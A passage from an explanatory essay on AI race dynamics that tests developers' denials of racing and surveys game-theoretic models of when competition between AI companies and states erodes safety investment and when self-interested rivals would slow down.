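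This looks like both halves of a vicious circle, though the evidence for the Chinese half is one person's remark. Transformer also argues that Americans have misread China's intentions. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would need. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they are pursuing AGI, so the competition is at least partly real, even if American officials may have exaggerated it.

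Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote in 2018 that race rhetoric also reflected real changes, such as competition for a limited number of researchers and China's announcement of ambitious goals. ÓhÉigeartaigh now calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that might be self-fulfilling. His view is not independent of Transformer's, because he is writing a paper on the subject with the article's author. In a literature review, He and Heeks report that other critics criticise talk of an "AI cold war" on much the same grounds, including that it creates self-reinforcing militarisation.

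If talk can start a race, denials might help to prevent one by lowering each side's estimate of *p*. But each side also hears more alarming messages, some of them from the same people. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. A Chinese reader who knows that story has little reason to be reassured by Altman's later statements about sharing AGI widely.

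### Testing a denial

Rivals can learn more from what a developer does when the wish to win and the fear of losing would lead to different behaviour.

A clear lead can test a developer's claim that it races only because it fears falling behind. Such a developer has less reason to race when it is well ahead, because it could use part of its lead for longer testing and still not be overtaken. If it keeps going at full speed, it probably wants something more than safety from its rivals, even if that is only revenue. The test is fair only if the lead is long enough. When the top model changes nearly every month, the company in front can reasonably say that it has no time to spare.

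Another is a rival's pause. If a developer says it would slow down if others did, and a competitor then visibly stops training, its condition has been partly met. A developer in the assurance game should now lower its estimate of *p*, and may well pause too. One that still wants to win will see a chance to get ahead. A developer that keeps going can no longer blame its speed on its rivals, though it may not be trying to beat anyone. It may simply want to build AI for its customers or for science. Outsiders should also consider why the competitor paused, because a company that stops for two weeks after an accident has not committed to a longer pause.

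Rivals can also ask for inspection. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, suggest that parties to an AI treaty could agree to internationally governed inspections, to check that they were transparent enough or to detect secret projects. A developer that has really paused has little to hide from an inspector looking for training runs. Good inspection also makes it less important whether a denial was sincere, because it changes the incentives of a developer that has lied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that cheats on a mutual pause gets 2 because its rival remains paused. If inspectors would catch the cheating quickly, the rival would resume, and both developers would end up close to −5. Even an ambitious developer would then prefer the 0 from a mutual pause.

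Refusing inspection isn't proof of bad faith, because an inspector might learn things that competitors would pay for. Han and colleagues distinguish openness about safety measures, which is probably helpful, from openness about source code and capabilities, which could make the competition fiercer. They also warn that sovereign states are hard to monitor, as treaties on climate and fisheries have shown. Inspectors might also mistake an honest error in a team's safety procedures for cheating, setting off a long round of retaliation. To deal with this, Han and colleagues propose adding apology and forgiveness to models of the race.

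The last test is whether a developer will commit itself to something regardless of what its rivals do. Suleyman's promise to abandon a system that might escape control and Amodei's promise to stop if he no longer believes that safe AI is possible are both commitments of this kind. OpenAI's old promise to assist a rival, by contrast, applied only if the rival was careful and close to AGI. An unconditional promise is better evidence, but only if outsiders can tell when the company ought to act on it. A fixed testing period before every release would qualify, because outsiders could check whether the company had waited long enough. If a competitor released a similar model first, completing the testing period anyway would show that the company was willing to lose something.

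Requiring an unconditional pause as proof of sincerity would be unfair, because a developer with no wish to win still does best to refuse if it strongly fears losing and thinks its rival is 80 percent likely to continue. Smaller commitments are better evidence of sincerity, because an honest but frightened developer can accept them. They must also be burdensome enough to make an ambitious developer hesitate, and nobody has shown how burdensome that is for AI companies.

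### Mixed motives and divided companies

AI executives, like most people, have several motives at once. The example still holds if a developer cares somewhat about winning, because an assurance game requires only that *w* be smaller than *d*. If *w* is 1 and *l* is 6, leading alone is worth −1, and a developer still prefers to pause if its rival does. But it will now continue if it thinks the chance that its rival will continue is above 40 percent, instead of two thirds, so a mutual pause is still possible but much more fragile.

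Outsiders can't measure someone's mixture of motives, and that person may not be able to either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the survival of the free world depended on beating China to AGI. Transformer reports that he then launched a hedge fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He may well have believed every word of the essay. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers the cynical explanation that people build a technology they think could kill them because they assume somebody else will build it and want to get rich first. The article warns that simple game theory like this often misrepresents how people think, but accepts that it may contain some truth. The tests of conduct don't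 require anyone to settle the question of motive, because a rival needs to know only what a developer will do when it has something to gain by racing.

A more serious problem is that the person denying the motive may not control the decision. The payoffs in the example belong to whoever decides whether to pause. A chief executive may not want to win, but investors who paid for a chance at enormous profits probably do. They can withhold money, and a board can replace the chief executive. Suppose a rival is 90 percent sure that the chief executive is sincere, but sees only a one in three chance that a sincere chief executive could hold the company to a pause. The rival should then put the chance of a pause at 30 percent and the chance that the company continues at 70 percent. This is just above the two-thirds threshold, so the rival races even though it thinks the chief executive is very likely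 sincere.

Personal sincerity still matters, because chief executives make many decisions about training and release, and employees who joined because of a leader's promises may leave if the company breaks them. Han and colleagues list public and employee opinion among the incentives that could support a safety agreement, and suggest that a bad reputation could stop a team from recruiting. To reassure a rival, however, a company would need a commitment that survives a change of leadership, for example in its contracts or articles of incorporation.

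Governments have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Under Biden, American officials tried to slow China's progress by restricting its access to advanced chips. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and his advisers preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips. A government deciding whether to trust an American promise of restraint has to consider what the next president might do, as well as whether the current one means it.

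## When does racing reduce safety investment?

A developer that refuses to pause still has to decide how long to test a new AI system and how many researchers to assign to safety. The best-known model of this choice is *Racing to the precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016. Economists and political scientists have since changed its assumptions one by one, which helps show what makes competitors cut corners.

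### A race between two teams

Each team in the model has a fixed capability, *c*, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. It chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level and equals one minus that level. If the winner chose 0.7, for example, the chance of disaster is 30 percent.

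A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, for an expected payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*.

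The laggard therefore accepts defeat if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same formula.

With a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.5 without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. At 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 percent, and the laggard gets 0.1 whether it overtakes or accepts defeat. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the laggard would get 0.3 by overtaking and only 0.14 by accepting defeat. It would overtake, so the leader's extra caution would have raised the chance of disaster to 70 percent.

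If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster drops to 20 percent. At 0.4 or below, the leader can be completely safe. Neither team has to become more skilful or more worried about accidents for this to happen.

### Enmity and ambition

Enmity is different from ambition. A very ambitious team has low enmity if it would be almost as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and a team with no wish to win has high enmity if it is afraid enough of losing. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which implies high enmity towards those states even if Anthropic's own aims are modest. OpenAI's old promise to assist a careful rival implied almost no enmity towards such a rival.

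Although the model gives every team the same enmity, the derivation above uses only the laggard's. The leader's risk of being overtaken depends on how much the laggard would mind losing. A leading company that sincerely stops caring who wins still can't take more precautions without risking its lead, unless the change also makes its rivals less afraid of it winning.

Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be, because it is measured on a scale from disaster to victory. Suppose a laggard rates its own victory at 10, its rival's at 6 and a disaster at 0. The rival's victory is 4 points worse than its own on a 10-point scale, so its enmity is 0.4. If it then learns that a disaster would be much worse and rates it at −10, the scale grows to 20 points and its enmity falls to 0.2. With a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level could rise from 0.25 to 0.5. Evidence about the danger of AI can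 therefore make a race safer even if the competitors like each other no better than before.

### More teams, or more skill

The full model has any number of teams and gives each a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Differences in capability usually matter more than the advantage from skimping on safety if µ is large, but if µ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more capable one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

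The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas in the 2013 paper. The last three columns differ in what the teams know about capabilities when they choose their safety levels.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | They know nobody's | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
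| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The comparisons between rows are more useful than the individual figures, which are not forecasts because nobody knows the enmity between real companies or how to measure safety on a scale from 0 to 1. Halving enmity in the first row roughly halves the risk when teams have some information. Doubling µ also reduces the risk, because a team gains less by skimping on safety.

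Going from two teams to five raises the risk in all three columns. A team benefits from its own caution only if it wins, and with five equal teams that happens one time in five. When capabilities are public, extra teams also make it more likely that somebody is close behind the leader.

The one exception is that more teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. With enmity at 1 and µ at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one.

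### The danger of knowing your rivals

The first row of the table shows the paper's most surprising result, that danger increases as the teams know more. For example, two strong teams might each have a capability of 1.9 when µ is 2 and enmity is 1. If each knows only its own capability, it assumes it is probably ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.95. If they learn that they are tied, the capability gap is zero and both cut their safety to zero.

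The same information can also increase safety. Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 0.4. If the stronger team doesn't know that its rival is weaker, it chooses a safety level of 0.8. Once both teams know the gap in their capabilities, the stronger team can choose complete safety.

Overall, public information is more dangerous than private information when µ is high, because dangerous ties are then more common than weak winners. A winner is weak only if every team is weak, and the chance of that shrinks much faster as µ grows than the chance that the top two teams are close. When enmity and µ are both low, public information can be safer, as in the last row of the table.

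In the model in "Racing to the Precipice" (Armstrong et al., 2013), teams are most careful when they don't know how capable any team is, including their own. The paper suggests that AI researchers at the time were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers are no longer in that position, because they can compare their models on public leaderboards.

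*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) questions whether the highest score always wins. In its model of two competing states, a higher score improves a state's chances but doesn't guarantee a win, and how much it helps depends on a number called decisiveness. If one state's score is 0.4 higher than the other's, it wins about 60 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, about 92 percent at 6 and almost always at 20. As decisiveness rises without limit, the model gives the same formula as the 2013 paper.

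Luck makes states more careful, because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory. It also changes how dangerous information is. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness, or how reliably a lead brings victory, is above 6. Below that, the benefit of learning that a rival is far away outweighs the harm of learning that it is close. So publishing progress figures, as OpenAI has decided to do with its perplexity scores, is most dangerous when competitors are hostile and close together and a small lead reliably brings victory.

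How decisive AI development is remains unclear. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one, because developers then know how effort turns into results. Companies that improve their models by repeating known methods with more computing power fit this description. But the top spot on leaderboards changes often, which suggests that a small lead doesn't give much advantage.

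The paper illustrates its results with the early atomic programmes. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. As the estimates converged, the United States spent heavily on the bomb and went ahead with the Trinity test, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

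A missile race in the following decade also shows how ignorance can be dangerous. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

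The missile race does not fit the model neatly. The Americans were wrong about their rival because it had misled them, whereas states in the model have realistic expectations about each other even when they lack exact figures. The result about dangerous ties also applies only when the rival really is close. In both episodes the rival was far behind, which suggests that accurate information would have reduced the pressure to hurry.

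Emery-Xu and his co-authors also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. This is important for AI because companies that are behind still train and release powerful models. When the loser contributes half of overall safety, each state's precautions put it at the same competitive disadvantage as before but provide only half of the protection. With an enmity of 0.8 and no information about capabilities, each state chooses a safety level 40 percent lower than when only the winner matters, unless the incentive for safety was already more than enough to make it choose complete safety.

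### A near prize and a distant one

The models discussed so far treat a race as a single contest. *To Regulate or Not*, by Han and co-authors, divides it into many steps, with a small payment at each one and a large prize at the end. Careless developers finish each step faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers in this model tend to copy whichever approach earns more rather than calculate an equilibrium, and they occasionally make mistakes or try something else.

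When the prize is near, it matters far more than the payments along the way. Suppose that carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and that the prize, spread over the steps of a safe race, is worth 2 per step. Two safe developers split the prize and get 1 each per step. Two careless developers also split it but finish sooner, so each gets 1.5 per step multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. If a careless developer races a safe one, the careless developer takes the whole prize and gets 3 per step multiplied by that chance, while the safe developer gets nothing.

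If the chance of a setback is 60 percent, two careless developers get 0.6 each, while two safe ones get 1 each. But a careless developer facing a safe one gets 1.2, so the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma and carelessness spreads.

If carelessness makes developers *v* times as fast, they are jointly better off being safe when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/*v*. Safe behaviour spreads only when that chance is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). When *v* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent, and the paper calls the range between them the dilemma zone. Above 67 percent within this zone, the payoffs are those of an assurance game, but a safe developer loses so much to a careless rival that carelessness still spreads.

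Developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move don't change these thresholds, probably because a careless rival gets most of what it wants before anyone can retaliate. Adding more developers enlarges the dilemma zone, because it becomes more likely that at least one is careless and wins. With enough developers, no level of risk is high enough to make safe behaviour spread.

When the prize is distant, the payments along the way matter more. At the same 60 percent chance of a setback, safe developers and those that copy their rivals come to dominate. Developers' incentives depend on when they expect the prize, so a company that expects AGI within two to three years, as Hassabis does, faces the incentives of a short race even if its forecast turns out to be wrong.

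When carelessness carries less than a 33 percent chance of a setback, the model treats it as good for everybody, and Han and his co-authors warn that regulation could then do harm. They also find that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race. These conclusions depend on who bears the harm. The model measures welfare by the developers' average gains, and a setback costs a careless developer its winnings. The results are similar when setbacks also hurt other developers, but the welfare measure leaves out harm to the public, so the conclusions would not carry over to a 30 percent chance of a public disaster.

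### Safety advances that encourage risk

Better safety research doesn't always make a race safer, because competitors may respond by taking more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two rivals that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a rival can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster.

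In an example from the 2022 version of the paper, one rival is ahead and enmity is 0.3. The rivals' behaviour depends on the chance that each deployment of the powerful version causes a disaster:

- Above about 20 percent, both rivals wait while the gap between them lasts.
- Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits and the leader deploys a weaker version.
- Below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

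A safety advance that lowers this chance from just above 17 percent to just below it therefore raises the overall risk. A bigger advance can still help, because once both rivals are deploying their most powerful versions, any further improvement in safety reduces the danger. These figures also assume the rivals settle on the safest equilibrium available, so they describe a fairly favourable case.

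Modest safety advances are more likely to backfire between rivals that are not very hostile, because bitter enemies may already be taking the largest risks they can. But greater enmity never makes the race itself safer. The paper suggests that researchers might sometimes delay sharing a small safety advance until they can make a larger one, though it warns against concluding that safety research is generally harmful.

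The same model suggests that a bigger lead does not always make a race safer. In *Racing to the precipice*, a laggard can win only if its score is higher than the leader's, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it can win by deploying an inferior system early. A hostile laggard with a reasonable chance of success may take that gamble, which can make the race more dangerous than a tie, because a laggard that caught up could achieve the same performance more safely. If the laggard is so far behind that gambling is hopeless, it gives up, and the risk is often at its lowest.

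An American lead over China could therefore give American companies time for safety work, as Amodei hopes, or it could push China into deploying systems it doesn't yet understand. The outcome depends partly on how large the lead is and how much Chinese leaders fear defeat.

### Many companies sharing the same resources

Armstrong and his co-authors recommend encouraging teams to merge. But in their model each extra team brings its own capability, so the industry's total resources rise with the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) separate the number of firms from total resources. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, the industry devotes more to speed and less to safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to disaster.

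Once the number of firms passes a certain point, building AGI has a negative expected value even for the firms themselves, but they still race. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. This could help explain why some executives warn the public about AI while investing billions in it.

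The effect of extra resources reverses at the same number of firms. Giving each firm more computing power can lower the risk in an industry with few firms, because they can do more safety work as well as move faster, but it raises the risk in a crowded industry. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk if there are only a few developers, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

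Having fewer competitors would also risk concentrating power, which is partly why Altman and Brockman defend rivalry. A model of disaster risk alone leaves out this benefit. The result also doesn't show how many frontier developers would be too many, since that depends on the size of the prize and the danger of the technology.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are closely related, but that in other conditions a firm may wait and learn from its rivals' experiments.

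### What if safety costs no speed?

These results share the assumption that safety slows a developer down or takes resources it could have used to move faster. This is true of some precautions, such as waiting six weeks for outside testers, and OpenAI says its pause in September 2026 was costly. But training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and customers may pay for that.

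*Racing to the precipice* assumes that each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit, and its result depends heavily on this assumption. If each unit of safety instead reduces capability by *k* units, the laggard must set its safety level Δ/*k* below the leader's to overtake, so the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/(*ke*). With a capability gap Δ of 0.4 and an enmity *e* of 0.8, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety level from 0.5 to 1.

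As the speed a team gains by skimping on safety approaches zero, even the smallest lead is enough for complete safety, however hostile the teams are. At zero, skimping gains a team nothing, so the number of teams and what they know about each other no longer matter. The effects of information that Emery-Xu and his co-authors found also disappear, because learning that a rival is close gives a state no reason to cut corners if doing so doesn't make it faster.

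In Han's short race, a developer that skips precautions without getting faster only ties with a safe one and risks a setback. Its only gain is the money saved on precautions, which is tiny compared with the prize, so the dilemma disappears unless the risk of a setback is also tiny.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, safety advances can backfire only if developers must choose between a powerful version of a system and a safer one. If the most powerful version were also the safest, rivals would have no safer version to abandon. The paper acknowledges that the most competitive design may sometimes also reduce shared risks. Even then, rivals would have to choose between deploying now and waiting to learn more.

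The fragmentation result requires speed and safety to compete for the same resources. It would weaken if safety work relied mainly on people who couldn't help build more capable models, or if the same research served both purposes. Computing power is harder to separate, because a chip running safety experiments can't train a new model at the same time.

Racing can be dangerous even when it doesn't reduce safety investment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a period of rapid progress, which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a fixed 5 percent of its computing power to safety and chooses how much to use for making its models more capable.

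When the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months with about a 6 percent chance. They spend the same share of computing power on safety in both cases, but under the limit they have more time to learn before they build their most dangerous systems. If they keep racing and each raises the share spent on safety to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 percent.

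Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate a mechanism and don't measure the real danger. The model also separates two causes of the extra speed: companies want the prize for coming first, and each bears only part of the harm its speed may cause. On average, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. Even companies with no interest in the prize would therefore go faster than is good for them as a group.

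Gan's result depends on safety knowledge accumulating with time and on advances in capability being dangerous in themselves. If the danger came only from having AI systems in use, at a rate that didn't depend on how capable they were, going faster would be safer because a slower race would expose people to the danger for longer.

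## When would self-interested rivals slow down?

A purely self-interested company or state will slow down if it gains more from restraint than it loses by giving up speed. Restraint might lower the chance of a disaster that would harm it too, or lead a rival to slow down as well. Five models give conditions under which these benefits are large enough, without relying on goodwill. The conditions differ largely because the models make different assumptions about what the rival does in the meantime.

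### How bad a disaster has to be

Roussel and colleagues model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. If a racing state wins, the chance of disaster is 15 percent. A state that pauses takes complete precautions, which slow it down, but it can still win.

A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. In a disaster, each state loses *C*, which can be greater than 1.

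When both states race or both pause, the frontrunner's chance of winning depends on the capability gap, Δ, divided by the uncertainty, σ. With a large gap or little uncertainty, the frontrunner is almost certain to win. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by *m*, which equals exp(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

Let *p* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Comparing its payoffs gives two thresholds for pausing:

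- If the rival pauses, the state should pause when *C* is at least *W*(1 − 1/*m*)(1 − *p*)/0.15 − 1.
- If the rival races, the state should pause when *C* is at least 0.85*W*(*m* − 1)(1 − *p*)/0.15 − 1.

Both thresholds fall as *p* rises, so the frontrunner pauses more readily than the laggard. At the levels of uncertainty the paper maps, the disaster must also be worse for a state to pause when its rival is racing than when its rival is pausing.

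For example, suppose the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), σ is 0.1, the gap is 0.2, and a disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good. The frontrunner then wins 88 percent of the time if both states make the same choice. If both pause, the laggard has a 12 percent chance of a safe win, worth 0.12. The laggard would do better to race against a paused frontrunner, because it would then win 38 percent of the time, which is worth 0.15 after allowing for the risk of disaster.

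The frontrunner still does better by pausing, because that removes the danger from its own system. It would win 62 percent of the time and get a payoff of 0.45, compared with 0.30 if it raced too.

Small changes to this example produce all four of the cases that the paper describes.

| Capability gap | Cost of disaster | Stable outcome | The paper's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | Both race | Preemption |
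| 0.2 | 3 | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Subversion |
| 0.2 | 4 | Both pause | Safe Harmony |
| 0.1 | 3 | Both pause or both race | Trust |

The last row is an assurance game. The smaller gap makes a mutual pause possible because the laggard now has a 27 percent chance of winning safely, and so less reason to gamble. But the frontrunner is less secure, so it will race if it expects the laggard to race.

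Either lowering the winner's advantage to 0.7 or doubling σ would also turn the original example into a mutual pause. The parameter σ measures luck, or how often the weaker state comes first. The paper interprets it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in its formulas somebody always wins.

The formulas also assume that if both states pause, one of them still ends up with perfectly safe superintelligence. In the example, the frontrunner expects an 88 percent chance of being that state. Such a pause is closer to a slow and careful race than to the moratorium the paper defends. Under an indefinite moratorium, neither state would get superintelligence, and the model doesn't show that a frontrunner would accept that.

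Roussel and colleagues concede that competition still dominates, but argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. The paper cites the 2023 statement on extinction risk, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and President Biden's executive order on AI. Most of this evidence is two or three years old, and Trump has since revoked the order. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

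### When a worse disaster deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that convincing leaders that a disaster would be severe may not slow the race. In this model, two states decide when to deploy AGI, and the game ends as soon as one does. The first to deploy pays for the deployment and takes most or all of the gains. If the system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, both states bear the same loss.

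Suppose that AGI has an 80 percent chance of working safely, and that a success is worth 50 to the state that deploys first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10, and a disaster would cost each state 200. The state that deploys expects 40 from success, minus 40 for the risk of disaster, minus 10 for deployment, or −10 in total. The state that waits while its rival deploys expects −40. A state that expects its rival to deploy therefore loses less by deploying first.

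If the loss from a disaster were 400 instead, the state that deploys would expect −50 and the one that waits would expect −80. Deploying is still better by 30, because the loss lowers both payoffs equally and so doesn't change the difference between them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

States in this example want to deploy first whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5, but they expect to gain from deploying only if it is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse disaster makes this region larger. Doubling the harm, for example, raises the upper limit to 112.5 but doesn't change the lower one.

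Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. A state that doesn't launch its missiles can usually expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold back. In the race, waiting offers no protection because the rival deploys anyway.

This result depends largely on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If neither state deploys, both get 0, which is better than −10. A state in the suicide region that expected its rival to wait would therefore wait too, as in an assurance game. Tan justifies the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, and contrasts the model with one from the RAND Corporation in which states choose before a race begins. In the RAND model, restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

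The cancellation also requires the rival's system to be just as dangerous whether or not the state waits. Suppose the rival would test for longer if nobody were chasing it, raising its chance of success from 80 to 96 percent. The state would then lose only 8 by waiting, which is better than deploying. A worse disaster would now strengthen the case for waiting, because waiting would make the disaster less likely.

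The opposite happens if a state thinks its rival is careless. If it believes the rival's system has only a 70 percent chance of working safely, it loses 60 instead of 40 by waiting. The worse the disaster, the more it gains by going first, a gain Tan calls the "saviour premium". So the people most worried about AI can have the strongest reason to hurry if they also distrust their rivals. Tan sees this reasoning at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, although Amodei has since denied that his strategy is to rush to build safe AI first. At most one developer can be right if several each believe they are the most careful.

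In this model, restraint is rational when the state that comes second gets a large enough share of the gains. In the original example, each state would prefer to let the other deploy if the second state received more than 37.5 percent. A penalty that fell only on the deploying state would also help, because it wouldn't cancel out. But Tan accepts that no company or government could put up a deposit large enough to match the harm of global ruin.

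### What a month's delay has to achieve

Companies can slow down without pausing. In Gan's model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable, and a smaller share means a later arrival. The useful question is how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a company will accept it.

Gan assumes that receiving the payoff a month later reduces its value to a company by 0.25 percent. A month's delay also lowers the company's chance of winning the commercial prize, which means a further loss of 2.5 percent. The company will therefore delay only if doing so raises its chance of surviving to collect the payoff by about 2.75 percent relative to its current level.

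But each company produces only a third of the danger, so the danger would fall three times as much if all three delayed together as it would if one delayed alone. A self-interested company therefore won't slow down unless a month's delay by everybody would raise the chance of survival by about 8.3 percent. At the 75 percent risk of catastrophe in the main scenario, that is an increase from 25 to about 27 percent. Under a rule that applied to all three, the delay would be justified by a gain of only 0.25 percent, because nobody's chance of winning changes if everybody waits.

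Gan divides the 8.3 percent into three parts.

| Pressure to go faster | Percent a month |
|---|---|
| Preferring to be paid sooner (discounting) | 0.25 |
| Ignoring the danger to the other companies | 0.50 |
| Competing for the prize | 7.5 |

These parts interact. Because a company counts only a third of the danger it shares with the others, it gives its private reasons for speed, including its wish to win the prize, three times the weight it should. If the companies stopped competing for the prize but still ignored the danger to one another, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If they took full account of the danger but still competed, it would fall to 33 percent. With both changes, it would fall to 6 percent.

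Gan chose the 7.5 percent to fit an assumption rather than measuring it. The assumption is that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on capability research, and Gan made the contest exactly strong enough for that to be their best choice. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of that spending the other two pressures can't explain. At this strength, a year's lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a company's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 55 percent. That is plausible, but nobody has compared it with what happens in the market.

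The split also changes with the danger. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, a racing company requires a gain of only 1.7 percent a month. If the chance is below about 12 percent, the companies would spend more than half of their computing power on capabilities even if speed didn't improve their chance of winning the prize. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are between 5 and 10 percent, though they aren't strictly comparable because they aren't estimates for full-speed development. Still, someone who thinks the danger is that low should be less confident that the prize drives the race.

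If one company alone adopts the pace that would be best for all three, the others reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is about a quarter of what the companies would achieve by slowing down together. But each company in this model chooses one share for the whole period, so none can make its restraint depend on what the others do later.

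### Watching the rival and responding

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete stop to a maximum. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Both firms face a continuing risk of disaster while the most capable AI model is above the threshold, and no risk otherwise.

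*Pacing*, in their sense, means that the firms advance together exactly as fast as the safety threshold. Whether they do so depends on how the hazard compares with the profit from extra speed. Suppose that safety advances at half the maximum speed. A firm developing at full speed increases its own profit at a rate of 20 percent a year and reduces its rival's at a rate of 15 percent. If both race, their profits grow by 5 percent a year, and if both pace, by 2.5 percent. With these invented numbers, and a hazard that stays constant above the threshold, there are three possibilities:

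- If the chance of disaster is below 2.5 percent a year, the extra growth is worth the risk and lasting restraint is impossible.
- Between 2.5 and 10 percent, both pacing and racing are equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but a firm whose rival is certain to race would sacrifice growth of 10 percent a year by slowing down alone.
- Above 10 percent, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races, so an all-out race is no longer an equilibrium.

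In general, the lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β) and the upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α. Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum development speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's development lowers that profit. Faster safety progress reduces both cutoffs, because a firm that develops only as fast as safety progresses then gives up less growth.

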